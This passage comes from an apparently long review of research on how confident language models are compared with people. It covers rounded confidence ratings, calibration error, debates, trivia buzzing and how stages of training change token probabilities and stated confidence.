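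GPT-5.2 therefore changed its numbers to suit the scale, but it lost some of the distinctions it had made before. On the scale that ended at 73, the models also mostly stayed within range and chose round numbers. They seem to settle on a rough level, usually close to the top of the scale, and then write a convenient number near it, rather than simply repeating "95".

A number or phrase can also mean something different in practice from its definition. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95, it had about an 85% chance of being right. *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* similarly fits a probability to each hedging phrase, based on how often the answers containing it are correct, and concludes that models' numbers for these phrases differ substantially from people's. A model can define "very likely" much as people do and still attach it to answers that are often wrong, so this result can be consistent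 with that of Petridis and colleagues, who found close agreement on most words.

### Are round numbers just common in training text?

Dai and Wang think models favor round numbers because such numbers are so common in their training text. As evidence, they cite a correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 between the token probability on multiples of five and how often the models wrote them. But a model picks its words using those same probabilities, so the two would be correlated whatever caused the preference.

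Models may favor 90, 95 and 100 when stating confidence because these numbers are common in sentences about being sure. The overall frequency of numbers in text would not explain the preference. *Benford's Curse* (2025) points to Benford's law, the tendency of numbers in real data to begin with a small digit such as 1 or 2. Numbers in training text probably follow it too, so a model that went by overall frequency should prefer 10 or 20 to 95.

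Number frequency seems to have some influence on calibration. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested whether token probabilities match the chances implied by two numbers in a text. Because developers hadn't published their training data, the researchers counted how often each number occurred in a public collection of three trillion tokens. When one number was much more common than the other, base models tended to be worse calibrated, while models with post-training tended to be better calibrated. Frequency alone can't produce opposite effects, so post-training must change how models respond to it.

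Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 base models and the assistants built from them for a random whole number, and calculated the exact probability of every possible answer instead of collecting samples. Excluding the two ends of the range, the base models chose multiples of ten at 0.92 to 1.12 times the rate expected from an even spread, so they had no general preference for round numbers. The assistants chose multiples of ten at 0.12 times that rate or less, and when the range was 1 to 100, their most common favorite was 42.

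The same kind of model may thus avoid 90 when asked for a random number and prefer it when asked how confident it is. This suggests that models have learned habits about which number suits which request, rather than simply favoring common numbers. People have such habits too. More than a quarter say 7 when asked for the first number between 0 and 9 that comes to mind.

Ansari's experiment leaves open whether base models round when they state confidence. The models generated random numbers, and the base models first saw two sample answers, 4 and 9, neither of which is round. A more direct test would show a base model several quiz answers with precise confidence ratings, such as 83% and 67%, and then have it rate new ones. If it still gave multiples of five, the habit would have come from its pretraining text. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports shifting a model's choice of number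 by altering its internal activity, but describes how such preferences arise in training as an open question.

### Cut-offs that select the same answers

A company might accept a model's answer when its stated confidence reaches some cut-off and send the rest to a person. If the model's confidence ratings are all 90%, 95% or 100%, cut-offs of 91% and 95% accept the same answers, but raising the cut-off from 95% to 96% rejects every answer rated 95%. For GPT-5.2 in the quiz study, that one-point change would have rejected 42% of all its answers.

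Merdjanovska and colleagues show the effect with film reviews. At one confidence cut-off, Qwen3-32B's accepted answers were 97.9% accurate, and a person would have had to check 23.6% of the reviews. Reaching 98% would require moving the cut-off to the next rating the model used, which would raise accuracy to 98.7% but increase the share to check to 39.7%.

To break the ties, the researchers used the probability of each digit the model could have written. Say the model writes 95. The first digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second had a 70% chance of being 5 and a 30% chance of being 0. The adjusted rating is

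10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) + (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0) = 91.5.

Another answer rated 95, but with less doubt about the digits, would get a higher score. On the film reviews, this turned 8 different ratings into 630 different scores, and the company could reach 98% accuracy by checking 28.1% of the answers.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. The larger jump added about 140 reviews, and the published accuracy figures imply that the model got only about 7 of them wrong. Checking about 25 of the 140 at random should bring accuracy to 98%, with a person checking about 26% of all the reviews. Across all four sets of texts, the digit method separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than the plain ratings did, and the calibration error hardly changed (0.234 compared with 0.235). The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

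Tied ratings can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and use the area under the curve as a score. Joining the points with straight lines assumes that any share of answers can be rejected, which isn't true when ratings are bunched. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared this with a stepped curve, which changes only where a real cut-off exists. A method that measured confidence by how often four sampled answers agreed ranked first of five with straight lines and last with steps. It produced the fewest distinct ratings because four answers can agree to only a few different degrees.

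### Bunching and calibration error

Bunched ratings also make expected calibration error depend more on how researchers sort them into bins. For example, a model might rate 100 answers at 90% and get 94 right, then rate another 100 at 95% and get 85 right. If both ratings fall in one bin, average confidence is 92.5% and accuracy is 89.5%, so the calibration error is 3 points. If they fall in separate bins, the gaps are 4 and 10 points, and the error is their average, 7 points.

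Dai and Wang found this problem in GPT-5.2's ratings on the academic questions. The calibration error was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held about the same number of answers. Differences that large could easily change which of two models looks better calibrated.

When a model uses only a handful of numbers, researchers can avoid choosing bins by treating each number as its own group. They would then report, for instance, that GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95. They would still need to pool the rarer numbers, because a model's accuracy on only five answers is weak evidence of its calibration.

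## People and models on the same tasks

A few studies give people and models the same task, so a difference in their confidence can't come from answering different questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans recruited online with chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on five tasks between late 2023 and early 2025.

Two of the tasks were predictions. About 500 people picked the winners of football games over ten weeks of the 2023 season. They got 60.6% right and had estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and had estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% and had estimated 65.7%. The chatbots made their football picks only once a week, so their figures are rough. In nine Oscar categories, people estimated that they had picked 4.3 winners and had actually picked 3.7. Gemini, Bard's successor, estimated 6.1 and got 6.1.

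### Estimating a score before and after

The other three tasks tested whether participants estimate their scores more accurately after doing a task. In one, they guessed what 20 amateur sketches depicted. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions designed to be hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. In the last, they answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. The university data were not online, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

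Participants had a short practice round with feedback and then estimated how many answers they would get right. They did the main task without feedback and estimated their score again.

| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Right | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
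| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

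On average, Gemini recognized fewer than one of 20 sketches, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash contrasts this kind of failure with a typical person who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and afterwards estimates 16.

People were worse at this than the example suggests. Their average estimate fell after all three tasks, which made it more accurate where it had been too high. On the trivia questions, though, the first estimate had been about right, and afterwards people expected fewer than the 11 correct answers they would get by guessing. Some of the improvement on the other tasks could therefore come from a general loss of confidence after a hard task. But on the sketches, people's average error shrank by 0.6 sketches while their average estimate fell by only 0.2. Lowering everyone's estimate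 by 0.2 could not have reduced the average error by more than 0.2, so people must have learned something about their own performance.

People lowered their estimates, but ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Claude Haiku's estimates fell and became more accurate on both of its tasks. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the experience of struggling to recall an answer, which a chatbot lacks, but this doesn't easily explain Haiku's results.

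Most of the models were overconfident, as people were on two of these three tasks, but some models were much further off than others. After answering the university questions, ChatGPT overestimated its score by 22 percentage points, people overestimated theirs by 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 3.

ChatGPT and people also differed in the direction of their errors, which the average size of an error doesn't show. After the trivia questions, ChatGPT's estimate was typically off by 3.4 questions and a person's by 3.7, so the two were about equally well calibrated by that measure. But ChatGPT's estimates were almost always too high, while people's errors went both ways and mostly canceled out. Running one chatbot a hundred times is like asking one person a hundred times, so it can't show how much a hundred people would vary.

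People and models were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On the sketches, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time for people and 76% for ChatGPT, where 50% would mean that the ratings were useless. On the trivia questions, the figures were 50% for people and 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* also describes both as only modestly able to make this distinction.

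People and ChatGPT were also overconfident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91. This could happen without a shared way of judging, because both found the same sketches hard, and any two judges whose confidence falls too little on hard items will then be overconfident on the same items. On the trivia questions, where people and models had trouble with different items, the correlation was close to zero.

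Seeing a model's answer can also make people more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that when people saw a model's answer and its confidence, their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Their overconfidence therefore more than doubled, from 7 to 15 percentage points.

### Deciding when to answer

In trivia contests, players have to judge when they know enough to answer. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used 243 questions made of clues that gradually get easier. Teams can buzz in at any point, earning 10 points for a right answer and losing 5 for a wrong one. A question about Van Gogh's self-portraits starts with a clue about an artist who cloned a missing body part from a relative's DNA and ends with one about the bandaged ear. GPT-4o buzzed early and answered "Rodin statues",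 while the human team waited and got it right.

Seventeen teams of experienced players and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B) played 93 quiz matches. The models buzzed when the token probability of their answer passed a threshold the researchers had set in advance. The peak rate of correct buzzes for the best quarter of human teams was more than twice that of the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers substantially more often than people did, especially early in a question.

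To check whether this was simply because people knew more, the researchers had 15 players write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. On most questions, people who had the right answer were more than 50% likely to buzz, while models with the right answer were less than 45% likely. People were also usually less likely than models to buzz with a wrong answer. Many of the weaker players were less accurate than the best models for most of a question but made better decisions about when to buzz.

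Both people and models sometimes buzzed too soon, but models did so more often. As the clues got easier, people became more likely to buzz when they had the right answer, while models became less likely to.

The questions put the models at a disadvantage, however. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked, and their instructions encouraged clues that led it to confident wrong guesses. Many of the questions were therefore trick questions for models, and trick questions made people look overconfident in experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues. The researchers had also set the models' thresholds using ordinary trivia questions, so the thresholds may have been too low for these questions. The results show that models can be confidently wrong where people are not, but probably exaggerate how often this happens on ordinary questions.

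Sung and colleagues also report that GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject. That is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that people are better calibrated.

### How often models' ranges contain the truth

People are especially overconfident when they have to give a range, and models seem to be as well. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of estimation problems from a student science competition. One problem is to estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Models had to give a range for the power of ten. Across three small models, ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time.

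Newer and larger models did worse on another test. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. The table compares the results of both tests with the ranges that Alpert and Raiffa collected from business students in 1969.

| Judge | Claimed | Contained the truth |
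|---|---|---|
| Business students | 98% | 54% |
| Business students | 99.8% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini, powers of ten | 90% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, powers of ten | 95% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, powers of ten | 99% | 64% |
| Eleven models, population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |

GPT-4o-mini's ranges were too narrow by an amount similar to the students', and for both, asking for more certainty hardly changed how often the ranges contained the true answer. The comparison is only approximate, because no people took FermiEval and the students answered different questions.

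Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model takes into account only part of the range of possibilities that its knowledge implies. If that part holds a share β of the total probability, and the model's full knowledge is well calibrated, then

chance that the range contains the truth = β × claimed level.

With β = 0.65, a 90% range would contain the truth 59% of the time and a 99% range 64%, so the claimed level would make little difference. The formula also roughly fits the students. With β = 0.6, it predicts that a 50% range would contain the truth 30% of the time and a 98% range 59%, and the students' ranges did so about a third and 54% of the time. The formula summarizes the error but doesn't explain why a person or model would ignore the remaining possibilities.

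There is some evidence that the information needed for better ranges was available in GPT-4o-mini. The researchers built ranges from the probabilities it gave to tokens for different powers of ten, instead of asking it for a low and a high figure. These ranges contained the truth 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. People's ranges also improved greatly in the small 1975 experiment that took a similar approach. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, which fixes the width of the range, the reasoning models had almost no overconfidence on average. How the question is asked therefore seems to matter for both people and models.

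The wording of the questions may also explain part of the very poor result on population statistics. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness and requested "a 95% confidence interval". That phrase often refers to the sampling error of a survey, which is small when the survey is large. A model that interpreted the phrase this way would give a narrow range, but that range would not express 95% confidence in its own estimate. Hobor and colleagues did not test other wordings.

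Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates but did not significantly increase how often they contained the truth.

A wide range can still miss if it is in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models predict ranges for the performance of algorithms. The ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, yet for seven of the models they contained the true result only 6% to 15% of the time, compared with 36.5% for random ranges. The eighth model, Claude, scored 39.4%, about the same as random. These errors come from both ignorance of the subject and overconfidence, because someone aware of their ignorance would have given even wider ranges.

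Statistical correction works much better than telling people to widen their ranges, the approach Alpert and Raiffa tried. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of each model's answers to measure how far the truth lay from its estimates, relative to the width of its ranges. They then widened the remaining ranges accordingly, and most models' ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time. The correction requires enough similar questions with known answers.

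### When both sides expect to win

A debate has one winner, so the two sides' chances of winning must average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, used this fact to measure overconfidence without deciding who won. Ten models debated one another on six policy questions, in 60 debates. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning.

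The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which they wrote before seeing any opposing argument. It rose to 77.7% after the second speech and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance.

Prasad and Nguyen call that outcome mathematically impossible for well-calibrated debaters, which is slightly too strong. Each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both believe they were ahead after making good arguments. This could not happen often enough to bring their average confidence to 83%.

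Some models might have been confident of winning because they rated themselves as stronger than their opponent. In another 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. Confidence was lower but still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the instructions gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

College debaters in a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep put their chances of winning at 65% on average. Models also overestimated their chances, and those debating their own copies started at almost the same level as the students. The students' answers varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with 8 for models debating other models and 15 for models debating their copies. Some models differed from the rest, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which initially gave itself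 only a 43% chance against its copy.

Prasad and Nguyen compare only the models' starting confidence with people's, so it is unclear whether human debaters also grow more confident as they hear the other side. Oskamp's judges became more confident as they read more of a case history, but nobody was arguing against them. The models were also assigned a side and given detailed instructions for attacking the opponent's case. The college debaters did not see these instructions. Arguing one side may itself raise a model's estimate.

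Models' confidence rose less, by only 3 points during the debate, when the researchers told them to think about both why they would win and why their opponent could. Similarly, people's overconfidence fell when Koriat and colleagues had them write down reasons for and against their answers.

### Standing by an answer

Models' confidence depends partly on whether an answer appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models on multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and the model then rated its confidence in it. On average, confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own.

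The increase again varied widely between models, at 35 points for Qwen3 30B and only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers also used each of a question's four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong and the model might never have chosen them. The test therefore measures the effect of where an answer appears in the conversation. The questions came from a widely used public test that the models may have seen in training, but this can't easily explain the difference, because both conditions used the same questions.

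Koriat and colleagues' experiments suggested that people also favor an answer once they lean toward it. The effect has the same direction in people and models, but its sizes are not comparable, because experimenters can't make a person believe they gave an answer just by moving it on the page.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence without leaving them any memory of their first judgments, another method that is impossible with people. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and they resisted changing it. But they gave much more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it.

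This second result differs from the human pattern, in which the strength of an objection hardly affected the confidence of Koriat and colleagues' participants. The comparison is loose because those participants thought of the objections themselves, while the models received advice. The result also seems to conflict with the debates, in which models grew more confident despite the opposing arguments. This may be because a debater has a side to defend, while a model that receives advice is free to change its answer.

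If choosing an answer raises confidence in it, the confidence a model states may reflect how ready it is to stand by the answer as much as how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that another decision would follow. It was later shown its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

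Kumaran measured how well confidence separated the answers a model showed from those it withheld, and right answers from wrong ones. Both measures run from 50% for chance to 100% for perfect separation. In four models without extended reasoning, confidence stated on a ten-step scale predicted whether the model showed an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 13 points. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 2 points. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

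The difference alone could be misleading. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they are genuine but noisy estimates of whether the answers are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma 4, changing internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed which answers the model later withheld.

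Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no relation between stated confidence and the choice to answer. Their models were much smaller than Kumaran's and had to work out whether answering was worthwhile under a points system, while Kumaran's only had to decide whether to show an answer. The link between confidence and commitment may therefore depend on the model and on how the choice is framed.

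People also act on their stated confidence when it is wrong, as they did in the chip game that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein devised. Models do the same, but the game does not show whether people's confidence is more closely related to their decisions than to whether their answers are correct. The trivia matches come closer to a direct comparison, because pressing the buzzer commits a player to an answer. In those matches, people's decisions to buzz depended more on whether they were right than the models' decisions did.

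## What training does to a model's confidence

Researchers can look for the source of a model's overconfidence by comparing versions saved at different stages of training. This gives better evidence than comparing two finished models, which also differ in size, data and design. Token probabilities and stated confidence need separate tests, because the same stage of training can make one worse and the other better.

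### What predicting text rewards

A base model learns by predicting text, and its penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities are honest. Suppose a model gives its first choice 70% and the only alternative 30%, in cases where the first choice is right 60% of the time. The average penalty is

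−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696.

The penalty would fall to 0.673 with probabilities of 60% and 40% instead. Training keeps adjusting the network to lower the penalty, so a consistent error like this one should disappear.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models from the AI company Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions that the model answered by naming a letter, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It got significantly worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

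The letters matter because without them, the probability of an answer would be split among its different wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues avoided this problem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, which are much less accurate.

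Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this kind of calibration should appear only if a model can predict from the question how likely it is to give a particular answer. To become less confident that the capital of France is Paris, for example, a model has to lower the probability of every sentence that leads to "Paris", starting with the first word. It therefore has to predict how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it starts writing. This is easy for a simple fact, but in a long calculation the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the calculation.

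The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict a model's spread of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Base models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead. If 30 of the 50 answers agree, the measured confidence is 60%, even if answers with that much agreement are nearly always right.

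This explanation combines a mathematical proof with an assumption that training finds every easy improvement. It covers only the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. A base model has had little practice writing "80%" after an answer, and the argument gives no reason to expect such a number to be accurate.

### The same models after post-training

Several before-and-after comparisons have found that post-training usually makes token probabilities less well calibrated. An early one, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, documented a higher calibration error after post-training but didn't analyze how the probabilities had shifted, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026).

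Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer models before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects:

| Model | Token error, base | Token error, finished | Stated error, base | Stated error, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
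| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Both errors rose in all six models, although the finished models answered more questions correctly. Most of the rise in token error came from the training, not the chat format. The finished models' average token error was 16 points higher than the base models' with the chat format and 13 points higher without it.

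The errors in stated confidence look so large partly because the researchers asked for a separate rating of each of the four options, three of which were wrong. A model that rated every option 100% would have an error of 0.75, and the finished Gemma 3 4B came close to that. The base models already had an average error of 0.39. Underconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 0.25, because only a quarter of the options were right, so some of the overconfidence in stated numbers was present before post-training. However, base models aren't trained to follow such requests, and some of their numbers may mean little.

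The damage to token probabilities can be fairly easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature, a single setting, largely corrected this on several tests. The adjustment works like the formula for extremizing averaged forecasts, but with a power below one, so it makes probabilities less extreme. With a power of one-half, for example, 95% and 5% become 81% and 19%. The order of the options stays the same, so preference training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

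Post-training may also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version on reworded questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings, while the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters as a base model, after it had learned from example answers, and after it had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The first two versions were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. This fits their theory, because learning from example answers uses the same penalty as predicting text, and learning from pairs does not.

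Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, followed another model, Olmo 2 7B, through three stages and measured its calibration error on trivia questions:

| After training on | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| Preferences between answers | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Right-or-wrong grading | 0.212 | 0.205 |

The error in stated confidence fell during training, while the error in token probability rose. Stated confidence started out much worse than token probability and ended slightly better. Tan and colleagues note that stated confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which may explain part of the improvement. More accurate answers would also have reduced the error. These results come from one small model on one set of questions. They don't contradict the rise in stated-confidence error in the six models above,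 because those comparisons began with the base model.

### Which kind of confidence to trust

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that fully trained chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. They estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers, because many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. On trivia, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 for the sampled answers and 0.068 for its stated confidence. GPT-4's errors were 0.078 and 0.024.

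Asking for several guesses helped further. When ChatGPT gave four possible answers to each science question, with a probability for every answer, its error fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues borrowed this idea from research on people, whose overconfidence also falls when they consider alternatives.

Tan and colleagues' results for newer models mostly agree. Across three finished models and five sets of questions, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token probability in 13 of 15 cases. But both were often poorly calibrated, with errors above 0.3 on many of the harder sets.

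Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion, that token probabilities are more reliable than stated confidence. They asked four chat models to label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". ChatGPT gave wrong answers labelled "certain" to 42% of all questions. When the researchers used token probability to classify answers as confident or not, confident wrong answers fell to 13% of all questions. However, they had set the cut-off for token probability using similar questions with known answers, and they made no such adjustment to stated confidence. Token probabilities may separate right answers from wrong ones better after an adjustment, while stated confidence is often closer to the truth without one.

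The two were only weakly correlated in all four models (0.13 to 0.38), so training that changes one need not change the other.

### How a preference becomes overconfidence

To train an assistant on human preferences, developers usually first train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between answers, so that it scores the preferred answers higher. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model scores confident answers higher whether or not they are right, this training will also make the assistant more confident in its wrong answers.

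Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that express high confidence. They added a confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer in a pair had a high rating and the better answer had a low one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the ratings.

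Reward models may penalize expressions of doubt more than they reward emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. A language model trained with these scores would learn mainly to leave out expressions of doubt. People also favored statements without hedges, relying on plain and emphatic ones nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones less than 10% of the time.

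Leng and colleagues also compared each of two models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, the models' stated confidence was spread across the scale before this training and concentrated at the top afterwards.

However, more confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. In the same paper's main experiment, ordinary preference training reduced the error in Llama 3 8B's stated confidence on four of six question sets when the model answered directly. Its accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points on those four sets, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays high.

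Prompts in ordinary preference data seldom ask for a numerical confidence, so a reward model's bias toward high numbers has few chances to affect training. The researchers tested the bias by adding a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and keeping the biased reward model. After training, calibration error was higher than before on five of the six sets. Judging by the published figures, average confidence on the common-sense questions rose from about 93% to almost 100%, while accuracy rose only from 72% to 77%. The confidence ratings also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

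This is the best evidence that reward models can cause overconfidence in stated numbers. It also shows that the effect depends on what the model is asked for in the training prompts. The evidence comes from small models whose stated confidence was already too high.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation for why models guess instead of answering "I don't know". As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes it, most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, it can expect 20 points from guessing every time and none from answering "I don't know". With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, guessing would instead score −60 on average.

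If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, guessing gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

One objection is that this explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess, add that it was only 20% sure, and earn the same 20 points, so this kind of grading gives it no reason either to report its confidence accurately or to exaggerate it. Another objection is that penalties for wrong answers help only if a model can act on its doubts. Ghosh and colleagues penalized wrong answers in their experiment, and the models' choices to answer or pass were almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Developers also choose what to reward in training and need not follow the benchmarks, though many use the same rule.

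The effect on token probabilities is more direct. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. A model that predicts text does best to give them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If only right answers earn a point, a model that gives the first answer with probability p can expect

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one has a 60% chance of being right. A model rewarded only for correct answers does best by always giving that one. Its accuracy is then 60%, compared with 52% if it gave each answer as often as that answer is right. But its token probability for the likelier answer is now 100%, which is 40 points too high. Tian and colleagues make the same argument about preference training, which rewards a model for putting its probability on the most preferred answer.

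Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared three Qwen3 models before and after training that graded their answers as right or wrong. On common-sense questions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, and its calibration error, measured from token probabilities, fell from 0.299 to 0.244. These figures imply that the model was already overconfident before the training and that its average confidence stayed at about 97% or 98%, so the error fell because its answers improved.

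This seems to happen because these models write out their reasoning before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models, and in 95% to almost 100% of those answers, the final choice had a token probability above 99%. By that point the reasoning has usually settled on an answer, and the last token copies it. Its probability reflects how clearly the answer follows from the reasoning, which may itself be wrong. Training also had very few lower-confidence answers to reinforce.

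### Does reasoning make stated confidence better?

Reasoning may be more useful for stated confidence, because a model can take into account the doubts and alternatives it has written down. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested this by varying how much a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrote before it answered. The researchers cut its reasoning short, or added the word "Wait" when it was about to stop early.

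Without reasoning, the model got 39% of the 270 questions right, and its stated confidence was barely related to whether it was right. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, that rate rose to 80%, and accuracy rose to 63%. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the rate from 66% to 84% while accuracy hardly changed (51% and 53%), so the improvement didn't come only from getting more questions right.

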